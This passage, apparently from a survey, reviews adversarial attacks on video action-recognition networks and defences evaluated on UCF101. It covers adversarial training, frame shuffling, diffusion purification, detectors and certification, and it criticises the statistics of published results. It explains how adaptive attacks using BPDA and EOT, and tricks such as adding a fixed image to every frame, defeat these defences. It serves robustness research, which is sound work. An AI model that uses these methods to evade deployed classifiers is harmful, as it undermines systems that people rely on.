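In the image-network attack, the surrogate and target networks lack several of these similarities. The surrogates were trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, and Wei and colleagues say they trained the video networks from scratch, without ImageNet weights. The attack still succeeded on roughly a third to two thirds of the UCF101 clips, depending on the image network. Transfer therefore does not require shared action videos, at least at 16 levels.

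The type of backbone seems to matter. All the victims were ResNets, and perturbations made on ResNet-101 beat those from the next best image network by 19 points on UCF101. Matching the depth as well didn't consistently help. On UCF101, the 50-layer versions of SlowFast and TPN were easier to fool than the 101-layer ones. But ResNet-101 also differs from the other three image networks in accuracy, so its perturbations might transfer better whatever the victim's backbone.

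Tang and colleagues varied the architecture and the training data separately. The table gives the success rates of FeatureFool on UCF101.

| Network used to make the feature map | Victim C3D | Victim I3D |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained on UCF101 | 70% | 74% |
| Other architecture, trained on UCF101 | 68% | 66% |
| Same architecture, trained on HMDB51 | 69% | 69% |
| Same architecture, trained on Kinetics-400 | 68% | 66% |

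The headline results are in the first row, where the source and victim networks share both architecture and training set. The setup allows them to be the same trained network, in which case these results don't measure transfer. The other rows measure transfer more fairly, and their results are only 1 to 8 points lower. Across all three datasets, changing the architecture lowered results by 6 points on average, and changing the training data lowered them by about 4.

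With 100 videos per cell, most of these differences could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues also never changed the architecture and the data together, although an attacker would usually face both changes at once. The feature map doesn't follow the surrogate's gradient on the attacked clip, so it has little opportunity to overfit to the surrogate. A PGD perturbation does follow that gradient and could lose much more of its effect on another network. The universal noise that Xie and colleagues tuned on C3D also worked almost as well on I3D, but like the feature map, it doesn't follow the gradient on the attacked clip.

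*Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) criticises earlier black-box attacks for assuming a restricted domain shift, meaning that the attacker's data closely resemble the victim's. To measure how much this assumption matters, a researcher could train the surrogate on half of the training groups in each UCF101 class and the victim on the other half, then compare transfer with that between two networks trained on the same half. Repeating the test with networks pretrained on different datasets, such as Sports-1M and Kinetics, would show how much of the remaining transfer depends on shared pretraining.

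## Do any defences hold up?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked clips, gives 3D networks some resistance, but on UCF101 it usually greatly reduces their accuracy on unattacked clips. Defences that alter the clip before it reaches the network have produced much higher accuracy under attack, but most of those results come from tests where the attack didn't account for the defence or didn't target it properly.

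### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose a defence P cleans a clip before the network F classifies it. An attacker who doesn't know about P computes gradients through F alone. An adaptive attacker treats the two as one network and follows

$$\nabla_x L(F(P(x)),y)$$

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, describe two techniques for defences that make this gradient hard to compute. If P has no usable gradient or needs too much memory, the attacker can run it normally on the way forward and pretend on the way back that it changed nothing. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it makes sense when the cleaned clip closely resembles the original. If P is random, the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore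 averages the gradient over K runs:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_xL(F(P_k(x)),y)$$

An adaptive attacker can always ignore the defence and run an ordinary attack, or leave the video unchanged, so a sound adaptive attack should never leave accuracy higher than an ordinary attack does, or higher than clean accuracy. If it does, it has missed perturbations that fool the network, and the result overstates the network's robustness. Several published results fail this check.

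### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(F_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training clips, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and a normal training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered clips. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes to each training step, which requires a lot of computation in a 3D network. The defence consists entirely of the network's weights, so white-box PGD already counts as an adaptive attack on it.

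Kinfu and Vidal tried this on the 3D ResNeXt-101 whose accuracy PGD had reduced from 92.3% to about 2%. They attacked every trained network with their tuned step size, which they found still worked best after adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on UCF101, with perturbation budgets in pixel levels out of 255.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered videos | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
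|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 8, tuned step (about 1.8) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
| Budget 8, half the tuned step | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |
| Budget 8, step of 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Budget 4, step of 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| Budget 12, step of 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Adaptive budget, 0 to 12 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
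| Curriculum, budget falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% | 5.40% |
| Curriculum, budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |

Training with the tuned attack left the network with a clean accuracy of only 28.8%, and training with badly tuned attacks at the same budget gave better results almost everywhere. Kinfu and Vidal conclude that the strongest attacks don't make the best training examples.

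The network trained on tuned attacks kept 48% of its correct labels under attack at a budget of 8, compared with 27% and 36% for the two networks trained with other step sizes. It resists attacks relatively well on the videos it can recognise, but it recognises too few videos. The tuned attacks may have been too hard from the start for the network to learn the actions properly.

Kinfu and Vidal's table gives little support for their further claim that training with a smaller budget than the attacker's makes a network more robust. Against a budget of 8, training at 8 with a step of 8 works better than training at 4, and against a budget of 15, training at 12 works better than both. The case for weaker training attacks depends mainly on the step size.

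They then tried varying the budget during training. Their adaptive version, which is unrelated to adaptive attacks, draws each batch's budget from the even numbers from 0 to 12. The probability of drawing a budget is proportional to the network's current loss at that budget, so training focuses on the budgets where the network performs worst. The curriculum version starts with unaltered clips and raises the budget as training proceeds.

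The rising curriculum, which increased the attack budget during training, gave the best robust accuracy in every column. The falling curriculum did much worse, even on unaltered videos, which it trained on last. That fits the idea that hard attacks early in training do lasting damage. But the gap between training and validation accuracy widened as the budget rose, so the network was partly memorising the attacked training examples. UCF101's small number of source videos probably makes this worse. Even with the rising curriculum, the network lost a third of its clean accuracy and still failed on seven out of ten videos at a budget of 8.

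The third variant appears to do far better. Kinfu and Vidal placed a generator in front of the classifier to turn attacked videos back into clean ones, and trained it alongside a second network that tries to tell its output from real videos. With an ordinary classifier, clean accuracy was 81.6% and accuracy at a budget of 8 was 59.8%. Training the generator and classifier together on attacked videos gave 81.1% and 63.8%.

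These results do not come from adaptive attacks, because Kinfu and Vidal computed the test attacks without the generator. They could have included it, since their training objective is defined with perturbations computed through the generator and classifier together. Without that test, the 63.8% is not comparable with the figures in the table.

Another of their experiments adds to the doubt. They trained on attacks that alter only part of a clip, such as a few frames, a patch or the border, and tested on 100 videos. The version with the generator fails the check because it scored higher under these attacks (81.9% to 86.6%) than on unaltered videos (79.3%). Without the generator, adaptive training scored 92.6% on unaltered videos, almost the same as the undefended network's 93.0%, and between 67.5% and 80.2% under attack. Against flicker, which they had left out of training, this version scored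 53.1%, only 11 points more than the undefended network.

### Training against several kinds of attack

Robustness to one kind of attack may not extend to another. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested this on UCF101 with the same type of network, 3D ResNeXt-101. They used PGD with a budget of 4 and three attacks that can change pixels by any amount, but only within a 30 × 30 rectangle, a ten-pixel border or 100 scattered pixels per frame. The last column gives the share of videos that the network labels correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks.

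| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Rectangle | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| PGD and rectangle | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| PGD and rectangle, separate normalisation | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

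Training on PGD examples helps against attacks that change scattered pixels but not against attacks that add a border. Training on rectangles has roughly the opposite effect. Training on both improves overall robustness but lowers accuracy on clean videos.

Lo and Patel attribute this drawback to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using averages and variances learned from the training data. Because clean and attacked clips have different statistics, a single set of averages and variances fits none of them well. Their method, MultiBN, therefore keeps three sets, one each for clean clips, faint noise such as PGD, and visible patches and borders. All three share the same convolutional filters. A smaller 3D network predicts the type of each clip and mixes the outputs of the three sets accordingly.

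The selector is an obvious target because accuracy depends on which set of averages it picks. When Lo and Patel chose the set by hand, perturbations made against the set for clean clips left accuracy at 21.3% with that set but 72.6% with the set trained for PGD. They therefore tried an adaptive attack that also pushes the selector towards a wrong choice. It worked less well than ordinary PGD, which they take as evidence that MultiBN is robust. But ordinary PGD already follows gradients through the selector, and adding a second goal may have made the attack less effective at changing the label.

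Kinfu and Vidal object that Lo and Patel tested only weak attacks. Lo and Patel's main attacks did use only five steps. The step size was 1 level, according to *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020), which reuses these settings, so PGD needs four of the five steps just to reach the perturbation limit. But Kinfu and Vidal's own rule also gives a step size of 1 at this budget, and their attack left undefended networks with 2.65% accuracy, close to Lo and Patel's 3.3%. Lo and Patel also varied the number of steps and the budget, and MultiBN stayed ahead of joint training with shared averages. The objection still matters for the trained networks, which may take more steps to fool, so the 44.6% is best read as an upper limit.

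Lo and colleagues tried to improve adversarial training by adding a block, OUDefend, late in a 3D ResNet-18 to repair the features passing through it. One branch enlarges the feature maps before shrinking them back, which preserves fine detail, and another shrinks them first to capture the wider context. The block adds 0.6 million parameters to the network's 33 million.

Almost all of the robustness on UCF101 comes from adversarial training rather than the block. Accuracy under five-step PGD was 34.18% with the block and 33.94% without it, a difference of about nine test videos. The block raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across six attacks, but more than three quarters of that gain came from the border attack, where accuracy rose from 74.81% to 81.76%. Lo and colleagues trained a separate network for each attack and didn't test any of these networks on an attack it hadn't been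 trained against. They report clean accuracy only for networks trained on clean videos, so their results don't show how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean videos.

### Training with a single step

Multi-step attacks make adversarial training slow, and training against a single step can produce a network that resists only single-step attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, try to prevent this by making fine detail unreliable during training. Their method, VFAT-WS, works as follows:

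1. Blur each frame to get its low frequencies, the broad shapes and colours. What the blur removed is the high-frequency detail.
2. Move the detail along by several frames and add it back, so that each frame has its own shapes but another frame's detail.
3. Make a stronger version that also mixes the detail in space and time.
4. Attack both versions with one gradient step from a random start.
5. Train the network to label the clips correctly and to give similar predictions for the weakly altered clip and both attacked ones.

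The new method is based on the idea that adversarial noise is mostly fine detail, which carries less of a video's meaning. Training a 3D ResNet-18 on UCF101 took 40 minutes with this method, compared with 102 for PGD training, 130 for Kinfu and Vidal's method and 229 for OUDefend. Wang and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that adjust their own step sizes. At a budget of 10 levels, accuracy was 35.71% with the new method, 32.09% with Kinfu and Vidal's, 30.99% with OUDefend and 30.44% with PGD training.

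Clean accuracy was 44.51% with the new method and 51.10% with no defence. The undefended figure is far below Kinfu and Vidal's 92.3%, which suggests that Wang and colleagues trained on UCF101 alone. The results may therefore not apply to a good pretrained network.

Some of the results are also suspicious because accuracy was higher under attack than on clean videos. Under PGD at 10 levels, a ResNet variant scored 44.29%, compared with 44.18% clean, and a video transformer trained with PGD scored 43.74%, compared with 40.22% clean. Either the tests used different videos or the attack was broken. The AutoAttack results are more credible because they stay below clean accuracy, but the ResNet variant's accuracy falls only from 39.23% to 37.58% as the budget grows from 10 to 16 levels, a smaller drop than in the other networks trained against attacks.

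A network that learns to rely on broad shapes and colours may also be more vulnerable to smooth perturbations. When random noise contained only the lowest frequencies, networks trained on shifted detail lost accuracy faster than an ordinary network. The noise of Xie and colleagues and the flickering attack are both smooth perturbations, and neither is among the nine additional attacks that Wang and colleagues tested.

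### Shuffling the frames

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues introduced shuffling, a defence that requires no training, in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. In their setting for I3D, the defence replaces each block of four frames with four consecutive frames starting one to three places earlier or later, chosen at random. Frames 10 to 13 might become frames 12 to 15, for example. The network classifies ten differently shuffled copies of the clip, and the defence combines the results.

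Shuffling preserves most of the accuracy because these networks depend heavily on appearance. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four networks all labelled correctly. When they replaced every clip with copies of one of its frames, the networks still labelled 62% to 69% correctly. Accuracy was higher on completely shuffled clips, so some motion information survives shuffling. One reason may be that three frames in random order are in forward or reverse order a third of the time. On artificial videos whose eight classes differed only in the direction of movement, a small 3D network reached 28.7% after complete shuffling, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

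An adversarial perturbation depends more on frame order than the video itself does. When the same researchers attacked I3D and then repeated a single altered frame throughout the clip, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% for repeated clean frames. The perturbation made for one frame does little harm at other positions in the clip.

The table gives their results with the defence, for attacks limited to 4 levels.

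| Network | Unaltered | Attacker ignores the shuffling | Attacker uses EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

Shuffling helps X3D least because a perturbation made for one of its frames also works on nearby frames. The last column fails the check on every network, because an attacker who knows about the shuffling does worse than one who ignores it. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because EOT can't cover so many possible frame orders. But their EOT attack was also weaker than the ordinary attack on undefended networks, leaving 5.5% accuracy on I3D instead of 0.3%, so it was probably a poor attack.

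Jiang, Chen and colleagues ran a stronger test of shuffling on UCF101. They used one video from each class, chosen so that their undefended networks labelled all 101 correctly. Shuffling lowered clean accuracy to 95% on a 3D ResNet with non-local blocks and 93% on SlowFast. Under PGD at 4 levels from an attacker who ignored the shuffling, accuracy was 84.1% and 74.2%. Shuffling gave no benefit against an attacker who averaged gradients over 20 shuffles. Accuracy was then 5.9% on both networks, compared with 8.9% and 7.9% under PGD without any defence.

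An even simpler way round the defence is to add the same image to every frame, because shuffling the frames then leaves the perturbation unchanged. In Hwang, Zhang and colleagues' own tests, this kind of perturbation reduced an undefended I3D's accuracy to 17.9%. They didn't test it against shuffling, but it ought to work nearly as well.

### Cropping, rotating and blurring

Plinskiy and colleagues compared shuffling with simpler alterations on 100 Kinetics-400 videos and pooled the results across many networks. The table gives robust accuracy for four of their seven attacks. The first two take repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels.

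| Defence | Iterative gradient sign | With momentum | Korhonen and colleagues' attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack (DISTS version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 65.0% |
| Shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 68.7% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.1% |
| Median over time | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 60.5% |

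Shuffling is practically useless against the iterative attack. It is more effective against Korhonen and colleagues' attack, but rotation and cropping are much more effective there. The last column is a weak test of the defences because the attack it covers hardly works even without one.

Plinskiy and colleagues ran adaptive attacks where they could differentiate or approximate the defence, but they don't mark which results are adaptive. The 5.3% for shuffling is consistent with an adaptive attack, since shuffling did well against attackers who ignored it. The mix of networks may also matter, because some of them, such as the Temporal Segment Network, average evidence from separately processed frames, so changing the order makes little difference to the video or the perturbation. Their software also includes VideoPure, but they give no results for it in this comparison.

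### Cleaning the video with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures or videos by removing noise step by step. To clean an attacked video, a defender first adds enough random noise to drown the perturbation and then lets the model remove all of it. If z₀ is the video in the model's compressed form, the noisy version after t steps is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

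where η is random noise and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A larger t hides more of the perturbation but also more of the action.

VideoPure replaces the random noise in this procedure with noise that the model predicts for the first frame, and copies that noise to all the other frames, which preserves more of the video's structure. It runs six noising steps and then six denoising steps, collecting seven estimates of the clean video as it goes. It adjusts each estimate to differ from the attacked input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent. The classifier then labels all seven, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

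Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested VideoPure and a plain diffusion defence that uses random noise on the same 101 UCF101 videos. Each attack could change pixel values by at most 4 levels. The temporal translation attack averages gradients over shifted clips, and DiffAttack saves memory by computing gradients through the diffusion steps in segments.

| Attack | VideoPure, non-local network | VideoPure, SlowFast | Plain diffusion, non-local network | Plain diffusion, SlowFast |
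|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| PGD, ignoring the defence | 94.1% | 75.2% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| PGD with BPDA | 100% | 90.1% | 72.3% | 80.2% |
| Temporal translation, ignoring the defence | 55.4% | 68.3% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Temporal translation with BPDA | 80.2% | 85.1% | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| EOT with BPDA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 39.6% | 52.5% |
| PGD with DiffAttack | 89.1% | 63.4% | 65.4% | 77.2% |

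As expected, attacks on the plain diffusion defence are stronger when the attacker knows about the defence. But against VideoPure, every attack that uses BPDA does worse than the same attack without it. On the non-local network, accuracy is even higher under PGD with BPDA than under no attack, so the attacker must be following bad gradients.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues partly intended this, saying that the adjustments and the voting should confuse the attacker's search and trap it in a poor solution. But an attacker may still find a successful perturbation with another method. VideoPure's average of 85.9% over the six attacks on the non-local network therefore means little. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so VideoPure's robust accuracy is at most 55.4% on that network and 63.4% on SlowFast.

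By the same standard, the plain diffusion defence scores at most 39.6% and 52.5%. These may be the most informative figures for purification on UCF101, because the attacks at least worked as they should. The defence lowers clean accuracy by only about 6 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 20 to 60 points for Kinfu and Vidal's network. However, the scores cover only videos that the networks originally labelled correctly, and an attack with more than ten steps or better gradients might lower them further.

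### Detecting an attack

A detector tries to recognise attacked videos so that the system can reject them. In a natural video, each frame closely resembles its neighbours after allowing for movement, and a perturbation can disturb this resemblance. According to Kinfu and Vidal, AdvIT, a detector from 2019, checks for such disturbances by estimating the optical flow between successive frames. It can flag an attacked video but can't recover the correct label. Lo and Patel mention a related method that also rebuilds altered frames from unaltered neighbours, but its designers tested it only against black-box attacks. If the attacker alters every frame, such a method also has no unaltered frames to rebuild from.

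*PAT* (2021) describes a network that checks each frame and flags a video when at least three look attacked. The network reached an AUC of 94.2%, meaning a randomly chosen attacked video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 94% of the time. The paper reports 97% for AdvIT on one kind of attack and gives no figure for the others.

The three-frame rule reduces false alarms, but it would let through a video with only one altered frame, which is often enough to fool I3D. An adaptive attacker could also add the detector's score to the loss and look for a perturbation that fools both networks. Consistency checks make this harder but not impossible. If the camera and the scene are still, for example, adding the same image to every frame leaves neighbouring frames as consistent as before.

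### Guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. The largest such size for a given video is its maximal safe radius. The proof gives a lower bound on this radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound.

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) extends this approach from images to video, for networks with both convolutional and recurrent layers. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification, describes the video version as a method for networks in which a CNN extracts features from frames and a recurrent network then processes them. Neither paper deals with filters that span several frames, so a certificate for C3D or I3D would need a different method.

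Randomised smoothing is a natural candidate because it works with any architecture. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the clip and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network chooses that label with probability at least p, then no perturbation with an l2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58.

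An l2 norm of 0.58 allows each of the 602,112 values in a C3D clip to change by only 0.19 levels out of 255 if they all change by the same amount. Certifying robustness to changes of up to 4 levels per value would require an R of 12.2 and, at the same p, noise with a standard deviation more than five times the whole brightness range. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues tried randomised smoothing on I3D, but only as an ordinary defence, without computing certificates. It lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 77.9% on their selected Kinetics videos, and accuracy under a 4-level attack was 44.4%.

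## How much can a result on UCF101 prove?

VideoPure's robust accuracy of at most 55.4% comes from tests on 101 videos, while Kinfu and Vidal's figures for adversarial training come from tests on 3,783. Many attack papers also test about a hundred videos, because a single targeted black-box attack can take tens of thousands of queries. A hundred videos are enough to show that an attack works, but rarely enough to rank two methods whose success rates are a few points apart.

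### How many videos do studies test?

*USAD* (2026), which describes a statistical method for detecting attacked inputs, has the smallest sample here. Its UCF101 test uses attacks on 65 videos from the first two classes in alphabetical order, Apply Eye Makeup and Archery, so it doesn't show how well the method works on the other 99 classes.

| Study | UCF101 test videos | Selection |
|---|---|---|
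| Kinfu and Vidal, adversarial training | 3,783 | the whole test set |
| *PAT*, detector | 3,783 | test set of split 1 |
| Li and colleagues, universal perturbation | 3,783 | the whole test set, with one class to hide |
| *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* | "more than 3000" | test set |
| Chen and colleagues, added frames | 500 | various classes, labelled correctly |
| Mu and colleagues, DeepSAVA | 200 | random, various classes |
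| Jiang, Ma and colleagues, V-BAD | 101 | one per class, labelled correctly by the attacked network |
| Zhang and colleagues, motion sampler | 101 | one per class |
| Li, Aich and colleagues, GEO-TRAP | 101 | one per class, labelled correctly by the attacked network |
| Wei, Chen and colleagues, temporal translation | 101 | one per class, labelled correctly by all six networks |
| Jiang, Chen and colleagues, VideoPure | 101 | one per class, labelled correctly by every network |
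| Tang, Xiao and colleagues, FeatureFool | 100 | random, labelled correctly |
| *USAD*, detector | 65 | two classes |

Five of the studies use one video per class, so no two test videos come from the same group and every class has equal weight. The equal weighting makes little difference, since every UCF101 class has between 100 and 175 videos.

The requirement that a network label a video correctly before the attack matters more. V-BAD and GEO-TRAP apply it separately to each attacked network, so two networks may be tested on different videos. The tests of temporal translation and VideoPure use only videos that every network labels correctly, which makes the networks comparable but favours easy videos.

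Two other studies hold out 30% of UCF101 for testing: the heuristic attack by Wei, Chen and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (2021). This may be a loose description of split 1, which holds out 28%, or a random split that puts videos from the same group in both the training and test sets. Both studies also attack a network they call C3D but cite later work by Hara, Kataoka and Satoh for it, and the second describes it as a 3D ResNeXt. Results for "C3D" may therefore come from quite different networks.

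### The margin of error

Suppose an attack succeeds on 91 of 101 videos, or 90.1%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with this result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of videos, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 82.7% to 94.5%. Even V-BAD's success on all 101 videos against I3D is compatible with a true rate as low as 96.3%.

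With 101 videos, each one is worth about one percentage point, so V-BAD's 98.0% is 99 videos and its 96.0% is 97. GEO-TRAP's 97.4% against I3D doesn't match any whole number of videos, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

With all 3,783 test videos and a rate of 90%, the margin shrinks to about 1 point either way. But this assumes that the videos are independent. Videos from one group are so alike that an attack that fools one of them may well fool the rest. A standard correction replaces n with an effective sample size

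$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the average number of videos per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If split 1 tests seven groups in each class, it has 707 groups with an average of 5.35 videos. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is about 1,190 videos and the margin is 1.7 points. At ρ = 1, each group counts as a single observation and the margin is 2.2 points. Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole groups many times and recording how much the result varies.

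Repeating an attack on the same videos doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of videos. Mu and colleagues ran their experiments ten times and give 99% confidence intervals. For noise in the first frame, the success rate on I3D was 10.12%, plus or minus 1.19 points. With 200 videos, the choice of videos alone gives a 99% margin of about 5.5 points, so their interval apparently reflects only the variation between runs. Averaging over several networks doesn't remove this uncertainty either. The 48.60% for temporal translation combines many pairs of surrogate and victim networks, but all of them use the same 101 clips.

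### Comparing two attacks on the same videos

When two attacks run on the same videos, you can't tell from their success rates alone whether the difference could be due to chance. The table shows two ways that attack A could fool the network on 80 of 100 videos while attack B fools it on 70.

| | Similar attacks | Dissimilar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 68 | 50 |
| Only A succeeds | 12 | 30 |
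| Only B succeeds | 2 | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 18 | 0 |
| p-value, paired test | 0.013 | 0.20 |

McNemar's test uses only the videos on which exactly one of the two attacks succeeds. If the attacks were equally good, the successful one would be equally likely to be A or B, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses rarely split as unevenly as 12 to 2, but a 30 to 20 split in fifty tosses is not unusual. A test that treats the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10 in both cases, so it understates the evidence for a difference in the first case and overstates it in the second.

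Published totals are sometimes enough to show that the difference between two attacks isn't statistically significant, even without the results for each video. On C3D, Tang, Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 70% for FeatureFool and 72% for an attack that adds scrolling comments to the video. If both attacks were tested on the same 100 videos, the p-value is at least 0.5, whichever videos each one fooled. The attacks could still differ by several percentage points, because the sample is too small to rule that out.

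Larger gaps can be conclusive. In targeted attacks on a CNN+LSTM, V-BAD succeeded on 94 of 101 videos and plain NES on 61. Even if NES succeeded on all seven videos where V-BAD failed, the p-value for the difference would be about one in a million, provided both attacks used the same videos.

### What the number of classes changes

Guessing at random among 101 classes gives an accuracy of 0.99%, or about 37 correct labels in the test set. PGD with a budget of 8 reduced the accuracy of Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network to 2.38%, which is close to chance. An attack can push accuracy below chance because it steers the network away from the correct label. The strongest attack by Inkawhich and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.08%.

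An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, but some wrong labels hardly matter. UCF101 has separate classes for Breaststroke and Front Crawl, for Diving and Cliff Diving, and for boxing with a punching bag and with a speed bag. Changing one swimming stroke to another counts as much as changing swimming to typing, although only the second would mislead someone who wants to know roughly what is happening.

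A simple way to separate these cases is to count how often the wrong label belongs to a different one of UCF101's five action types. The count needs a baseline because half of the classes are sports. A wrong label chosen at random would stay within the same type 49% of the time for a sports video, but only 4% of the time for a video of human-human interaction.

A targeted attack on UCF101 has 101 × 100 = 10,100 possible pairs of true and target class. Jiang, Ma and colleagues choose a random target for each video, as do Li, Aich and colleagues, so a test on 101 videos covers 1% of the pairs, with one video for each. Most random targets are dissimilar to the true class, and there is a 36% chance that none of the 101 videos is assigned its most similar class. Such a test measures the difficulty of an arbitrary change fairly well, but it provides little information about an attacker who can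 choose a convenient target.

### UCF101 compared with HMDB51 and Kinetics-400

Jiang, Ma and colleagues ran V-BAD against I3D on three datasets with the same budget, which allows a rough comparison.

| | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 101 | 51 | 400 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 0.99% | 1.96% | 0.25% |
| Pairs of true and desired class | 10,100 | 2,550 | 159,600 |
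| Frames per input | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Clean accuracy of I3D | 91.30% | 63.73% | 64.71% |
| Average queries, untargeted | 3,642 | 1,152 | 1,012 |
| Average queries, targeted | 60,687 | 34,260 | 54,528 |

Untargeted attacks took more than three times as many queries on UCF101 as on HMDB51 or Kinetics-400. Higher clean accuracy may be the reason, since a more accurate network probably gives the correct class a larger lead. Testing only correctly labelled videos doesn't remove this difference, because a video that the network barely gets right is still easier to attack. The CNN+LSTM fits this explanation, since its accuracy and query count were also highest on UCF101. The number of classes can't explain the result, because HMDB51 has fewer classes than UCF101 and Kinetics-400 has more.

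An attack that needs many queries on UCF101 may need far fewer on a dataset that is harder for the network to classify. For targeted attacks, the difference in queries between UCF101 and Kinetics-400 is small, perhaps because on Kinetics-400 the attacker also has to raise the score of one particular class above those of 399 others.

HMDB51, which has about 6,800 videos, is a common second dataset, but testing one video from each of its 51 classes gives a sample of only 51. If an attack succeeds on 46 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 79% to 96%. Kinetics-400 has about 20,000 validation videos, so it allows much more precise tests if enough computing power is available.

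### Converting success rates into robust accuracy

For untargeted attacks, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, provided the attacker doesn't alter videos the network already misclassifies. Two of Kinfu and Vidal's adversarially trained networks show why a study should report both clean accuracy and success rate. At a budget of 8, the accuracy of the network trained on tuned attacks falls from 28.8% to 13.9%, a success rate of 51.7%. The accuracy of the one trained with a rising budget falls from 61.1% to 29.2%, a success rate of 52.2%. The two networks are about equally robust by success rate, but the second labels about twice as many attacked videos correctly.

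FeatureFool's attack on I3D has a success rate of 74%, which lowers the network's accuracy from 61.7% on clean videos to a robust accuracy of about 16%. With the same success rate, a network with a clean accuracy of 98% would have a robust accuracy of about 25%. This calculation assumes that the 100 attacked videos are typical of all the videos the network labels correctly.

For targeted attacks, the formula gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because it counts videos that end up with a wrong label other than the target as correct. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 videos correctly, and a targeted attack changes 40 of those 90 to the target label and 30 to other wrong labels. The targeted success rate is 44%, so the formula gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the network now labels only 20 videos correctly.

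A fooling rate can also overstate an attack's effect. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* defines its fooling ratio as the percentage of adversarial videos that the network misclassifies. If those videos include some that the network misclassified before the attack, an attack that changes nothing would score 20% on a network with 80% accuracy.

### Scoring one clip or the whole video

Suppose a classifier labels a video by averaging its scores over K clips, and the attacker alters k of them. Let a be the correct class's average lead over some wrong class in the unaltered clips, and b that wrong class's average lead in the altered ones. The wrong class overtakes the correct one only if

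$$k\,b>(K-k)\,a$$

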